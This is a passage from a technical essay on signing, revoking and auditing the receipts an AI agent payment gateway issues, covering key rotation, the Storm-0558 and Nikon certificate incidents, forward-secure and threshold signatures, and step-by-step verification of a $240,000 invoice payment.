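The safest place to generate the key is inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs on request and never releases the private key. The manufacturer's administrators then have no key file to copy.

An HSM doesn't check whether a receipt is true, so a hijacked agent running under the gateway's user account can send it a false denial and get back a valid signature. The HSM still limits the damage, because the agent can sign only while it has access, whereas someone who copies a key file can keep signing from anywhere until verifiers stop accepting the key.

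Barker and Barker advise recording each use of an active key. If, for example, the HSM counts 676,812 signatures but the gateway's chain has 676,800 receipts, twelve signatures are unaccounted for, and the manufacturer should find out what was signed.

#### One key per purpose

An organisation should use a key that signs receipts for nothing else. Barker and Barker give an example of how two purposes can conflict. An organisation should destroy a signing key at the end of its term, but it may have to keep a decryption key for as long as it has data encrypted with that key. It can't meet both requirements if it uses one key for signing and decryption.

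Separate keys also limit what a thief can forge. If the gateway signs both its receipts and its commitments to the chain's length with the same key, someone who steals that key can forge receipts and a commitment that matches them.

#### Rotation

Barker and Barker suggest using a private signing key for at most one to three years, then destroying it. They chose this range mainly because the risk of unauthorised access grows the longer a key is used, and less because of the algorithm's strength. When people install keys by hand, they make mistakes, so a few well-controlled changes may be safer than frequent ones.

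Destroying the key also protects the auditor. If the manufacturer really destroys it in June 2027, nobody can use it in 2029 to sign a receipt dated 2026. She can't confirm the destruction from outside, though, and Barker and Barker warn that simply deleting a key may leave traces of it on the device.

The public key has to last years longer than the private key, because every later check needs it. If the manufacturer drops the old public key from its website after a rotation, the auditor's program can no longer check any receipt signed with the matching private key. A company with an embarrassing approval on file would benefit from this, so the auditor should keep her own copy of the public key.

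A hash chain can continue across a key rotation if the first receipt signed with the new key contains the hash of the last receipt signed with the old one. The manufacturer does not need to re-sign old receipts. If it does, the change is visible because Farley includes the signature in the hash that links receipts.

Farley also recommends publishing each key with a validity window, `valid_from` and `valid_until`, and advises verifiers to check it. The draft's sample key list has neither field, and the draft doesn't specify which date to compare with the window. If a verifier uses the date in the receipt, whoever holds the key can choose a date inside the window.

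### Storm-0558

In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China began reading government officials' email. The group used one of Microsoft's private keys to sign access tokens, which a mail server accepts as proof that a user has logged in. In 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board reported that the attack had affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

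Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. According to the board, Microsoft changed such keys by hand and stopped doing so in 2021 after a change contributed to a major outage. The key was seven years old when the group used it, and Microsoft's servers still accepted it.

They should also have refused the key because it was for consumer accounts, and the group was using it to get into organisations' mailboxes. Microsoft explained in September 2023 that it had been publishing its consumer and enterprise keys in a common list since 2018. The software library it gave its developers for checking signatures didn't automatically check which kind of account a key was for, but the developers of the mail system assumed it did when they switched to the common list in 2022. From then on, a valid signature under a consumer key was enough to open an enterprise mailbox.

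Giving each key one purpose therefore does little good unless verifiers enforce that purpose. An auditor could make the same mistake if the manufacturer lists the keys of its invoice gateway and a test gateway together. Farley's sample list gives a key's purpose only as `"use": "sig"`, meaning signing, and this would be the same for both gateways. The auditor has to record in her own configuration which key belongs to the invoice gateway.

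Microsoft first suspected that the key had leaked through a crash report from April 2021, but said in March 2024 that it had not found a crash report containing the key. The board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained it. Microsoft could replace the access tokens without knowing when the key was stolen. Tokens are valid only for a short time, so it could block the key and users could get new ones. But an auditor who rejects every receipt signed with a stolen key may lose years of evidence.

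### A theft on a timeline

Suppose the following happens to the gateway's key in 2027:

- On 1 March, a thief copies it.
- On 5 March, he signs an approval of the $240,000 invoice, dates it 20 February and registers it in a public log.
- On 10 March, the manufacturer finds out and stops using the key.

The gateway issues 2,400 honest receipts a day and registers each one in the log the same day. Over the 282 days from 1 June 2026 through 9 March 2027, it has issued 676,800 honest receipts. The auditor could decide which receipts to accept in three ways.

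She could trust the date in the receipt and accept everything dated before the theft. The thief's approval would pass because he backdated it, and she would also reject the 21,600 honest receipts from 1 to 9 March.

She could reject every receipt signed with the key, as Farley suggests in warning that all receipts signed with a compromised key "become suspect." She would then reject the forgery, but also the denial from September, which the gateway signed almost six months before the theft.

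The third option is to use the time the log recorded the receipt. Figuera uses this rule in Sello, where the registry of services' keys gives each revoked key a `revoked_at` time. A verifier rejects any receipt the log recorded at or after that time. The thief can write any date in the receipt, but he can't make an honest log record it in February.

Whether this catches the forgery depends on the revocation time. Here are the results if each revocation takes effect at the start of the day:

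| Rule | Forged approval | Honest receipts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the receipt, cut-off 1 March | Accepted | 21,600 |
| Reject everything under the key | Rejected | 676,800 |
| Log time, revoked from 10 March | Accepted | 0 |
| Log time, revoked from 1 March | Rejected | 21,600 |
| Log time, revoked from 1 February | Rejected | 88,800 |

If the manufacturer uses the day it discovered the theft, which is the obvious choice, the forgery passes. Figuera acknowledges this gap and says the rule limits the damage to receipts logged between the theft and `revoked_at`. To close it, the manufacturer must find out when the thief got the key. If it isn't sure, it can choose an earlier date, but verifiers will then reject another 2,400 honest receipts for each extra day. If it has no idea, as in Microsoft's case, the only safe date is the day the key came into use, and the third rule then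 gives the same result as the second.

Revocation can also exclude genuine receipts that reach the log late. Help Net Security's *Asqav* describes a signing tool by Gomes Marques that can sign actions offline and upload them when the connection returns. If a gateway signed a genuine receipt on 20 February but couldn't upload it until 2 March, a revocation from 1 March would exclude it. A verifier couldn't tell it apart from the thief's approval using the log.

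If the manufacturer sent the auditor a commitment on 28 February, giving the number of receipts and the last hash, she can check whether an approval dated 20 February was in the chain by then. She will find the honest receipt there, even if it reached the log late, but not the thief's approval. This check works only if the gateway puts every receipt into the chain.

The manufacturer may also have a reason to choose an early date. If the gateway really did approve a payment on 5 March that it should have refused, the manufacturer could invalidate the approval by claiming that someone stole the key on 1 March. Before accepting a retroactive revocation, the auditor should ask how the manufacturer arrived at the date. The revocation notice should also go into the log, so that the manufacturer can't later pretend to have announced it sooner.

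Some owners of agents that use Sello could still accept the thief's receipts for up to 24 hours after the manufacturer revokes the key, because they may keep a copy of the key registry for that long.

### Whether Sello's rule is new

Figuera calls the rule a "separately defensible novelty". To Figuera's knowledge, no existing transparency log or agent receipt format bases revocation on the log's time instead of the signer's.

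The idea is much older. When Adams and colleagues defined the standard timestamp protocol in 2001, they gave the example of using a timestamp to show that someone signed a document before the certificate was revoked, so that a verifier can still accept the signature. Windows has long treated signed programs similarly. A program's signature can remain valid if a timestamp shows that the developer signed it before the revocation date.

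Barker and Barker describe the same reasoning without a log. In their example, someone receives a signed message on day 1 and later learns that a thief had the key by day 15. The recipient may still trust the message because it arrived before the theft. They add that a timestamp can also show that the message predates the theft, but the value of the signature then depends on the timestamp. They note that other people have less reason to be convinced, because the recipient might have obtained the key and altered the message.

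Sigstore also comes close. Its verifiers can use the log's timestamp to check that someone signed during the ten minutes a certificate was valid, but this covers expiry, not revocation.

Figuera may be right that no other format for agents' receipts has the rule. Farley's draft, for example, lacks it. But the claim holds only for that narrow application, which uses a public log instead of a timestamp authority.

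The older standards also handle revocation dates better. In Cooper's certificate standard, an entry in a revocation list can have two dates, the date of revocation and an "invalidity date", which is the known or suspected date of the compromise. For the stolen gateway key, these would be 10 March and 1 March. A verifier who sees both knows which receipts are in doubt and when the owner announced the problem. Sello has only `revoked_at`, and Figuera doesn't say which of the two dates it should be.

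### Nikon's revocation

A revocation date can't separate honest records from false ones if the signer was unreliable from the start. Nikon had this problem with photographs in 2025.

On 27 August, Nikon (2025) released new software for its Z6III camera and a service that lets the camera sign its pictures. The signatures follow the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard for recording where an image came from and how it has been edited. According to Nikon's manual, photographers import a certificate from an outside vendor into the camera, because Nikon doesn't issue certificates.

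Within days, a photographer who writes as Horshack found a way around it, using the camera's ability to combine several exposures into one picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) explains that a user could combine signed and unsigned photos into a single authenticated image, so the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. Horshack got the camera to misuse its key without stealing it, just as a hijacked agent can get an HSM to sign a false denial.

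Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, according to an email quoted in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, and suspended the service the next day. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then announced it would revoke every certificate issued so far. Fixing the camera's software would not have been enough, because pictures already signed this way would still have passed verification.

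Honest photographers also lost their proof. A news photographer who had signed real pictures since August now had signatures under a revoked certificate, as Horshack did. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) found that the available tools didn't check for revocation by default, so many people checking the pictures wouldn't have noticed any change. Horshack's images failed only when someone forced the check. A tool would therefore accept or reject the real pictures and the fakes together, depending on whether the check was turned on.

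Trusted timestamps would not have let verifiers keep trusting the genuine pictures from Nikon's camera. The flaw was in the software that introduced signing, so there was no earlier period in which every signed picture was reliable. Timestamps would help if someone stole a camera's key on a known date, and Canon (2026) includes them in the C2PA system it announced for news organisations in May.

A bug in a gateway could put the auditor in the same position. If the gateway wrote its software version into every receipt, she could reject only the receipts from the faulty version, or only those of the type that the bug affected, and keep the rest.

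### Limiting what a thief can do

A stolen key is less useful to a thief if it expires sooner. If the gateway had used a new key every day, with a certificate valid only for that day, the key stolen on 1 March would have been useless on 5 March, as long as verifiers checked the log's time against the certificate. Sigstore's certificates are valid for even less time. But a thief who still has access to the gateway can steal each new key as it arrives.

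#### Forward-secure signatures

Daily keys normally require a new certificate every day. A forward-secure signature scheme avoids this by keeping one public key while the private key changes. Time is divided into periods, and at the end of each one, the signer computes the next private key from the current one and erases the current one:

sk₁ → sk₂ → sk₃ → …

The signer computes each period's secret key from the previous one, using a step that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Each signature includes its period number, and the verifier needs only the original public key to check it. Someone who steals sk₂₀, the secret key for period 20, can compute sk₂₁ and every later key, but not sk₁₉.

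A simple version uses ordinary Ed25519 keys:

1. The gateway generates 365 key pairs, one for each day of the year.
2. It arranges the public keys in a hash tree and gives the auditor the root, which becomes her trust anchor.
3. Every receipt carries that day's public key and a proof that this key is in the tree at the position for that day.
4. At midnight, the gateway erases the private key of the day that has just ended.

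The proof takes nine hashes, which together with the key add 320 bytes to each receipt. The receipt contains its own verification key, but the auditor can check that key against a root she already trusts.

With this scheme, the thief who broke in on 1 March would find only the keys for 1 March and later, so he couldn't sign an approval for 20 February. The auditor would reject his forgery without needing a log, even if the manufacturer had set the revocation date to 10 March. She would still need a revocation date for receipts from March, because he would have those keys.

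Changing the private key once a day is enough to stop a thief from inventing receipts for earlier days. Figuera is therefore too pessimistic in calling Sello's rule the best available without a new key for every call.

Forward security works only against people who gain access to the gateway after it has erased the old keys, so it doesn't protect the auditor from the manufacturer, which could have kept a copy of all 365 keys.

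#### Threshold signing

In threshold signing, several machines each hold a share of the private key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to produce a signature, without ever putting the whole key together. FROST, a threshold signing protocol published as an internet specification in 2024, can produce signatures that verify as ordinary Ed25519 signatures, so the auditor's program wouldn't need to change.

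Suppose there are three shares, any two are enough to sign, and a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each one, independently of the others. His chance of getting at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. If the same administrator looks after all three machines, the thefts are not independent, and the real figure could be close to 1 in 100 again.

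An outside company could hold a share of the signing key that is required for every signature. If it compared the date in each receipt with its own clock and refused to sign when they differed, the manufacturer could no longer backdate a denial. The company wouldn't have to know whether the agent really asked for $240,000.

Asqav has a similarly named feature, which Help Net Security describes as an "m-of-n threshold scheme" that requires several approvals before a critical action goes ahead. These approvals control whether the agent may act, but they protect the signing key only if the approvers also hold shares of it.

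### When the algorithm weakens

A large enough quantum computer could calculate an Ed25519 private key from its public key. For old receipts, the effect would be the same as if every Ed25519 key had been stolen. Anyone with such a computer could take the gateway's public key from the auditor's files, work out the private key and forge an approval dated September 2026.

SHA-256 would hold up much better. Farley estimates that finding an input for a given hash would still take around 2¹²⁸ steps, which is infeasible, so the hash chains and hash trees can stay as they are and only the signatures need replacing.

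The usual replacement is ML-DSA, a signature algorithm that NIST standardised in 2024 and that should resist quantum computers. Asqav already signs with ML-DSA-65, the middle of its three sizes, and Farley recommends it for new installations. But Ed25519 is the only algorithm Farley requires verifiers to support, so an auditor's program could comply with the draft and still be unable to check a receipt signed with the recommended algorithm.

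ML-DSA signatures also take up more space. An ML-DSA-65 signature is 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. At 2,400 receipts a day, with signatures written in hexadecimal as in the acta format, a year's signatures would take up about 5.8 GB instead of 112 MB. A company can easily store that much, but it may be a burden for small devices.

A chain may contain receipts signed with either algorithm, so the gateway can switch without starting a new chain. But the verifier checks each receipt with the algorithm named in it, so once Ed25519 is no longer safe, a forger can get a fake receipt accepted by naming Ed25519. Verifiers then have to reject Ed25519 receipts unless something else shows that they existed while the algorithm was still secure.

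Barker and Barker advise against protecting data with an algorithm that will expire before the data does. For example, if NIST decides that nobody should rely on Ed25519 after 2035, and the manufacturer's receipts must remain checkable for seven years, the gateway should stop signing with Ed25519 by the end of 2028. NIST has moved such dates into a separate document on changing algorithms. It lists the latest revision, a draft from October 2024, as under internal review.

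#### Renewing old timestamps

The manufacturer can't usefully re-sign the denial of 2026 with ML-DSA in 2032, because the new signature would only show what the company said in 2032. Barker and Barker recommend protecting retained data again with a stronger algorithm. For receipts, the way to do this is to add a new timestamp to the old one:

1. In September 2026, a timestamp authority signs the hash of the denial, using an algorithm that is secure at the time.
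2. In 2032, while that algorithm is still secure, the manufacturer collects the denial, its timestamp, and the certificates and revocation lists needed to check them.
3. It hashes all of this together and gets a new timestamp from an authority that signs with ML-DSA.
4. It repeats the process before ML-DSA or the hash function weakens.

A verifier in 2040 starts with the newest timestamp, which shows that the older timestamp existed in 2032, when nobody could forge it. The older timestamp shows that the signed denial existed in 2026, when nobody could forge an Ed25519 signature.

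Putting all 676,800 receipts in a hash tree and getting one timestamp for the root takes the manufacturer little work. The hard part is doing it on time. If the manufacturer waits until 2036 and someone could already forge the first timestamp in 2035, the new timestamp shows only that the file existed in 2036.

If the hash function is weakening, the manufacturer must hash the original receipts again with a stronger function, because a new timestamp on an old hash would not stop someone from finding a different receipt with the same hash. The manufacturer can do this only if it kept the receipts themselves.

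Receipts still need renewal even when they are signed with an algorithm that resists quantum computers. Asqav adds a standard timestamp to every ML-DSA signature, but if the timestamp authority signs with an older algorithm, the evidence of when the agent acted will expire before the signature on what it did.

### Replacing a trust anchor

The auditor pinned the gateway's key in the summer of 2026. For a planned change in June 2027, she can do the following:

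1. The manufacturer signs a statement with the old key that introduces the new one, and she verifies it.
2. She confirms the new key's fingerprint through another channel, such as a call to a number she already had.
3. She adds the key with the old key's limits, and her program accepts it only from the date of the change.
4. She tests the program with a receipt it should accept and one it should refuse.
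5. She keeps the old key, but only for receipts that the log recorded before the change.

If someone has stolen the old key, its signature on the statement is worthless, because the thief can use it to introduce a key of his own. If the auditor's program installs new keys automatically, the thief's key will replace her trust anchor. Barker and Barker note that if someone compromises a root key, everyone who relies on it has to install a new trust anchor, which typically requires expensive physical procedures. For one auditor and one gateway, a visit to the manufacturer may be enough.

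Visiting each verifier is impractical when there are thousands. DNSSEC has an automatic procedure instead, in which a program that sees a new root key signed with the old one waits 30 days before trusting it. If a thief used a stolen key to sign the new one, the stolen key's owner has that long to notice and revoke it.

The manufacturer can also prepare for a theft when it hands over the first key. It generates the next key at the same time, locks the private half in a safe and gives the auditor a hash of the public half. If someone steals the current key, the manufacturer retrieves the next private key and publishes its public half, which the auditor checks against the hash she already has. The thief can't introduce his own key, because its hash won't match. The method fails if the manufacturer kept both private keys on the same machine.

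## Checking a chain of receipts from request to outcome

With the right keys in her configuration, the auditor can check a whole payment instead of a single receipt. Suppose the manufacturer changes its rules on 15 September 2026, the day after the denial. The gateway now holds any payment above $50,000 until the finance director approves it, and it also needs evidence that the goods have arrived. On 16 September the agent asks again to pay the $240,000 invoice. In April 2027 the auditor receives seven records of what followed:

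| Link | What the record states | Signer | Her anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The agent may request supplier payments of up to $250,000 until 31 December | Treasury department | Treasury's key, which she got in person in the summer of 2026 |
| Policy | The published rules with this digest apply from 15 September | Treasury department | The same treasury key |
| Evidence | The goods arrived on 11 September | Dockside, a fictional warehouse company | Dockside's key, which she got from Dockside |
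| Decision | The gateway held the request at 10:02 on 16 September | Gateway | The gateway's pinned key |
| Approval | The finance director approved this request at 10:41 | Finance director | The director's key, whose fingerprint she confirmed in person |
| Execution | The gateway sent the request at 10:42 and received a reply | Gateway | The gateway's pinned key |
| Confirmation | The bank paid the supplier $240,000 on 17 September | Bank | The bank's key, which she got from the bank |

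A colleague prepares a second file to test her program. It describes the same payment but has three planted defects, in the policy, the evidence and the approval. Every signature in it verifies under a key she has accepted, so a program that checks only signatures would pass both files.

### The procedure

1. Before opening the file, she writes down which records the payment should have left and which key she accepts for each.
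2. She verifies each signature with that key and ignores any key in the file.
3. She checks that nobody had revoked the key by the time the log recorded the record.
4. She checks that all the records concern the same request.
5. She compares the request with the agent's authority.
6. She recomputes the policy digest, finds out which rules were in force at the time, and reads them.
7. She tests whether the evidence came from someone independent of the manufacturer.
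8. She looks for an approval signed with the approver's own key.
9. She compares the request the director approved with the request the gateway sent and the payment the bank made.
10. She checks the receipts against the commitments she received at the time, in case some are missing.
11. She reports on each link separately.

The verifier keeps checking after a failure, because the other records may still be sound. Toraman requires her to report a failure only against the object that failed. If she can't verify a commitment to the chain's length, for example, she should report an unverified commitment, not a truncated chain. Toraman measured two places where a shipped program gets this wrong.

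### Matching the records to one request

The records can all be genuine and still describe different payments, so they need a common value computed from the request. The acta format offers `action_ref`, which Farley recommends for comparing receipts from different systems. But `action_ref` doesn't cover the amount or the payee, so a request for $40,000 and one for $240,000 could share the same value. The auditor should instead compute the hash of the whole original request herself and compare it with the hash in the director's approval and both gateway receipts.

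Hashes from different formats may not be comparable. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) removes timestamps, request numbers and credentials from a request before hashing it. A program that hashes the complete request gets a different value for the same payment. Toraman says a shared digest should come with an identifier for the method that produced it, and a verifier who doesn't recognise the method should report "indeterminate" instead of a mismatch.

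Equal hashes only show that the records refer to the same request. They don't show that anyone authorised it or that the bank paid.

### Authority across several agents

In the auditor's file, treasury authorised the payment agent directly. Suppose instead that treasury authorised a purchasing agent, which then delegated the payment. The purchasing agent shouldn't be able to pass on more authority than it had.

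Munoz makes this checkable by having each child permit identify its parent and the rules for comparing the two. A verifier may report success only if the child's authority is equal to or narrower than the parent's. The result covers only the fields in the published comparison rules, which in Munoz's reference implementation are fewer than the fields the issuer enforces. If the rules compare amounts and expiry dates but not payees, a child permit could drop treasury's list of approved suppliers and still pass. The auditor's report should therefore name the fields the program compared.

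Delegation is harder to check when it crosses company boundaries. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To get a refund, the user has to find out which agent made the mistake.

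Some agents in such a chain may not use signed grants. Sweeney (2026), replying to the proposal on a mailing list, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which one or more steps rely on cookies, API keys or custom session tokens. An API key is a shared secret, so anyone with a copy can use it, and the service can't identify who did.

A claim that the agent had treasury's authority fails if any step fails. To use invented numbers, suppose two signed grants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, and a step that relies on an API key has a 1 in 10 chance. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one step is false is

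1 − 0.999² × 0.9 ≈ 10.2%

Nearly all of this comes from the API key, and adding more signed grants can't reduce it. The auditor should therefore grade the chain of authority by its weakest step and say which step that is. Two independent confirmations of the same fact, however, are stronger than one, because a forger has to fake both.

Two features of the new formats could hide a weak step. In the sample records by Kühlewind and Birkholz, the field `delegation_chain` is a plain list of names, while the cryptographic proof is in the access token, so an auditor who has only the list has an unproven claim about who delegated to whom. In Toraman's format, a company that forwards a receipt can wrap it in an envelope signed with its own key. A strong signature on the envelope doesn't show that the agent signed the receipt inside, so Toraman requires verifiers to report the results for the envelope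 and the receipt separately.

### Which rules applied

The decision receipt contains the digest of the gateway's rules. Farley asks issuers who want outsiders to check this to publish the rules on their own domain, at `/.well-known/acta-policies/` followed by the digest. The auditor's program downloads them and rebuilds the manifest:

```json
{
  "construction": "acta-policy-digest-v1",
  "engine": "cedar",
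  "files": [
    { "name": "approvals.cedar", "sha256": "40be…e917" },
    { "name": "limits.cedar", "sha256": "9a63…2c5d" }
  ]
}
```

It then compares the manifest's hash with `policy_digest`. (Versions of Farley's gateway before 0.10.0 used other methods and kept only 16 hexadecimal characters. Farley says verifiers should treat those values as labels.)

Both of the auditor's files pass this test. A match shows that the receipt refers to these rules, but the manufacturer can publish as many sets of rules as it likes. The auditor also needs to know which set was in force:

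| Rules | In force from | Payments above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| D₁ | 1 June 2026 | The gateway refuses them |
| D₂ | 15 September 2026 | The finance director must approve them |
| D₃ | 1 October 2026 | Any department head may approve them |

The file without the defect cites D₂, which is correct for 16 September. The defective file cites D₃, which took effect two weeks later. Either the gateway loaded the new rules early, or someone wrote the receipt in October and backdated it. If a public log recorded the receipt in September, she can rule out the second explanation.

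Under Farley, a verifier that checks the policy must compare the digest with the rules currently in force. That suits a program deciding whether to honour a permission now, but it is wrong for an audit. If D₃ is still in force in April 2027, a program that follows this rule will reject the sound receipt and accept the defective one. Farley exempts audits from the 24-hour limit on a receipt's age but not from this comparison with current rules.

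The published bundle doesn't show which rules applied on a given day, because its only date is when someone generated it. The audit contract could make new rules take effect only once treasury has registered a signed notice in the log. The auditor could then download the log and work out which rules applied on any day. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) describes a comparable record, which an operator should issue whenever it changes the agent's model or policy. An operator could still write that record late, so it also needs an outside timestamp.

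Finally, she has to read the rules to check that they lead to the recorded decision. Toraman leaves automatic re-evaluation of a policy out of scope and forbids anyone to present a receipt as proof that they do. For this invoice, reading the rules is enough, because D₂ plainly requires the gateway to hold a payment of $240,000.

### When evidence counts as independent

A decision receipt in the acta format can list the evidence behind the decision. The entry for the delivery could look like this:

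```json
{
  "dimension": "x-maker:delivery",
  "state": "satisfied",
  "source": {
    "authority": "Dockside Warehousing",
    "ref": "sha256:71d0…a36f",
    "kid": "dockside-2026",
    "alg": "EdDSA",
    "sig": "5fc8…19be"
  },
  "as_of": "2026-09-11T15:40:00Z"
}
```

The gateway writes all of this, so Dockside's name proves nothing. Farley allows a verifier to count the entry as independent only if all four of these conditions hold:

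1. The entry contains a signature by the source.
2. The verifier obtained the source's key out of band, and its identifier matches `kid`.
3. The verifier's own trust policy places that key outside the control of whoever signed the receipt. At the very least, it must be a different key.
4. The signature verifies over the claim, which consists of `dimension`, `ref`, `state` and, if present, `as_of`.

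In the defective file, the gateway signed the delivery claim with its own key and put its own identifier in `kid`. The auditor already has that key from an outside source, since she needs it to check the receipt. The entry therefore meets conditions 1, 2 and 4 and fails only condition 3. Farley calls this self-corroboration.

A more careful forger would give the gateway a second key and label it `dockside-2026`. A program that only checks whether the two keys differ would then accept the claim. The auditor would catch the forgery because she got Dockside's key from Dockside.

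Dockside's genuine signature doesn't cover the invoice or the gateway's decision, so the manufacturer could attach it to several receipts and use one delivery to support two invoices. She has to get the delivery note, check that its hash matches `ref`, and compare the goods on it with those on the invoice. She should also check that no other paid invoice relies on the same note.

### Who signed and who approved

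The gateway's `require_approval` shows that it held the payment. It doesn't show that anybody approved it afterwards.

In the defective file, a later receipt signed by the gateway names the head of purchasing as the approver, but he signed nothing. Toraman treats such a name as text, because a receipt verifies equally well whether it names the real approver or someone who has never had a key. Toraman recommends that the gateway's operator issue a receipt only if the named person has signed an approval, but a verifier can't tell from the receipt whether the operator followed this rule.

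The valid file has a separate approval that contains the hash of the request and is signed with the finance director's key. This shows that somebody with that key approved this payment. That person could have been an assistant who had borrowed the director's security token, and a signature can't show that the signer read the invoice.

The approval must also come before the payment. The times 10:41 and 10:42 come from the manufacturer's own systems, so she needs outside evidence. A log entry recording the approval, made before the bank's payment on 17 September, would be enough.

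Each approval should also cover only one payment. Toraman suggests single-use permissions with an expiry date but doesn't define a format for them. Without single-use permissions, the manufacturer could use the director's approval twice, and she would have to check the bank's records for a second payment.

### From the decision to the bank

Neither an `allow` nor a missing execution receipt is evidence of whether a tool ran. Farley says reviewers commonly mistake the first for evidence that it did and the second for evidence that it didn't. According to the acta draft, the fields `tool_duration_ms` and `sandbox_state` distinguish a receipt written after execution. But the draft elsewhere defines `sandbox_state` as the state at the time of the decision, so only `tool_duration_ms` is a reliable sign that a receipt was written after execution.

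#### The request that left the gateway

Munoz connects a decision to its execution with two hashes. A permit contains the hash of the request that the gateway authorised, and a closure record, written afterwards, contains the hash of the request that the gateway sent. If someone changed the payee between authorisation and sending, the hashes should differ.

In Munoz's reference implementation, the program copies the second hash from the first, so the two match regardless of what the gateway sent, unless someone has tampered with the records. To protect against changes, the program separately checks the request before sending it and rejects it if it has changed since approval. An auditor can't confirm from the matching hashes that this check ran.

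The hash could also fail to reveal a duplicate payment. The fields that Munoz removes before hashing include idempotency keys, which let a payment service recognise a repeated request and pay it only once. Two requests for $240,000 with different keys would have the same hash, and the service could pay both.

#### The reply that came back

Toraman's value `EXECUTED` covers a request that the gateway sent or only tried to send. Mih separates these stages more clearly, marking an action as `planned`, `dispatched`, `confirmed`, `failed` or `reverted`. A record may use `confirmed` only if it contains a hash of the reply. Another field shows whether the gateway observed the result itself or another program reported it. The verifier works out the level of assurance from the record and reports any claim that exceeds that level.

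A hash of the service's reply doesn't prove what the service sent, because the operator supplies the hash. For example, the manufacturer could write its own "paid" message, hash it and record the payment as confirmed. The verifier could detect this only by checking the hash against the service's own copy of the reply.

Mih also grades how much the other party contributed. The top grade, `full_bilateral`, is meant to show that both parties signed the result, but the verifier derives it from the structure of the record and doesn't check the other party's signature at this stage. A manufacturer could get the top grade without the bank's involvement by filling in a plausible hash and reference number and setting `substantive` to true. The auditor must therefore obtain the bank's signed half and verify it under the bank's key.

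She compares the bank's confirmation with the request in her own file. The amount, the supplier's account and the invoice number match, and the bank's statement for September shows only one such payment.

### The auditor's report

For the sound file, she reports:

| Link | Signature valid | Anchored | Independent | Complete | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | Whether treasury had withdrawn the authority |
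| Policy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, from a full download of the log | Whether the gateway really ran these rules |
| Evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | What was in the boxes |
| Decision | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, against September's commitments | Whether the agent wrote the request |
| Approval | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | Whether the director read the invoice |
| Execution | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, against September's commitments | Whether anyone also paid by another route |
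| Confirmation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for this account in September | Whether the manufacturer owed the money |

"Complete" here refers to the records of that type that the signer issued, and not to events that nobody recorded.

Three rows change for the defective file:

| Link | Signature valid | Anchored | Independent | Complete | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | That the decision followed the rules in force |
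| Evidence | Yes, by the gateway | Yes, to the gateway's key | No | Unknown | That anyone outside confirmed the delivery |
| Approval | Yes, by the gateway | Yes, to the gateway's key | No | Unknown | That the head of purchasing approved anything |

The bank's confirmation is equally reliable in both files, so she can report that the supplier received $240,000. She cannot report that the manufacturer had properly authorised the payment. Marking the whole file "valid" or "invalid" would hide which of these she could confirm.

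Some "no" entries under "Independent" matter more than others. Delegation and approval are the manufacturer's own acts, so its signature is the right one to look for, as long as she can tell when it signed. Outsiders can observe goods arriving or money moving, so she should want an outsider's signature for those events.

Toraman proposes five results for the relationship between two signers: the same key, separate keys under one administrator, separate roles in one organisation, independent organisations, and unknown. Only signatures from independent organisations would count as independent evidence. None of the programs Toraman reports on can establish the relationship automatically, so the auditor has to determine it herself.

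"Not established" can also have several causes. Toraman distinguishes cases where nobody made the claim, the verifier received no acceptable evidence for it, the question doesn't arise, or the evidence leaves the matter open. The missing approval is a case of the second kind. The head of purchasing may have signed something that isn't in the file, so the verifier should ask for it before alleging forgery.

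### How the designs compare

No format covers all seven links:

| Design | Delegated authority | Human approval | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farley | No dedicated record | A hold, but no approver | A second receipt after execution |
| Toraman | The kind of party behind the action | An approver's name | Sent or attempted |
| Munoz | Parent and child permits | Left to another specification | Hashes of the request and the replies |
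| Mih | References to outside records | A flag, with linked records for held actions | Five stages, with an optional link to the other party's record |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | A record of each delegation | Records of approvals and changes in permission | The called service's own record |

Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture is the closest to what the auditor needs. The user's system, each agent and each called service record their own part, and a shared identifier links the records. An auditing service independent of all of them signs the records and submits them to a public log. Agents can instead store each other's records, but Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this requires more trust in the agents' operators. They also say the architecture can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators in every role collude.

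The architecture is still an outline. The formats for its records are still listed as possible future work, and the sample fields are placeholders. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session on the subject, but the IETF declined on 6 July. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new revision of the architecture in September.

The other designs also differ in who runs the log. Munoz lets the permit issuer run it if the issuer discloses this, whereas Emirdag assigns it to an independent custodian. A log run by the manufacturer adds little for an outside auditor. Munoz's reference implementation doesn't yet produce the signed envelope that the specification requires.

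Dapr, an open-source runtime for distributed applications, stores a history of each workflow's steps so that it can resume after a crash. Version 1.18 can sign that history, which would help the manufacturer detect edits to the steps in its database. Dapr programs normally get their certificates from Sentry, a certificate authority that the operator runs. If the history's signatures rely on those certificates, an outside auditor still depends on the manufacturer, so she still needs the bank's record.

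### A sound chain with a false statement

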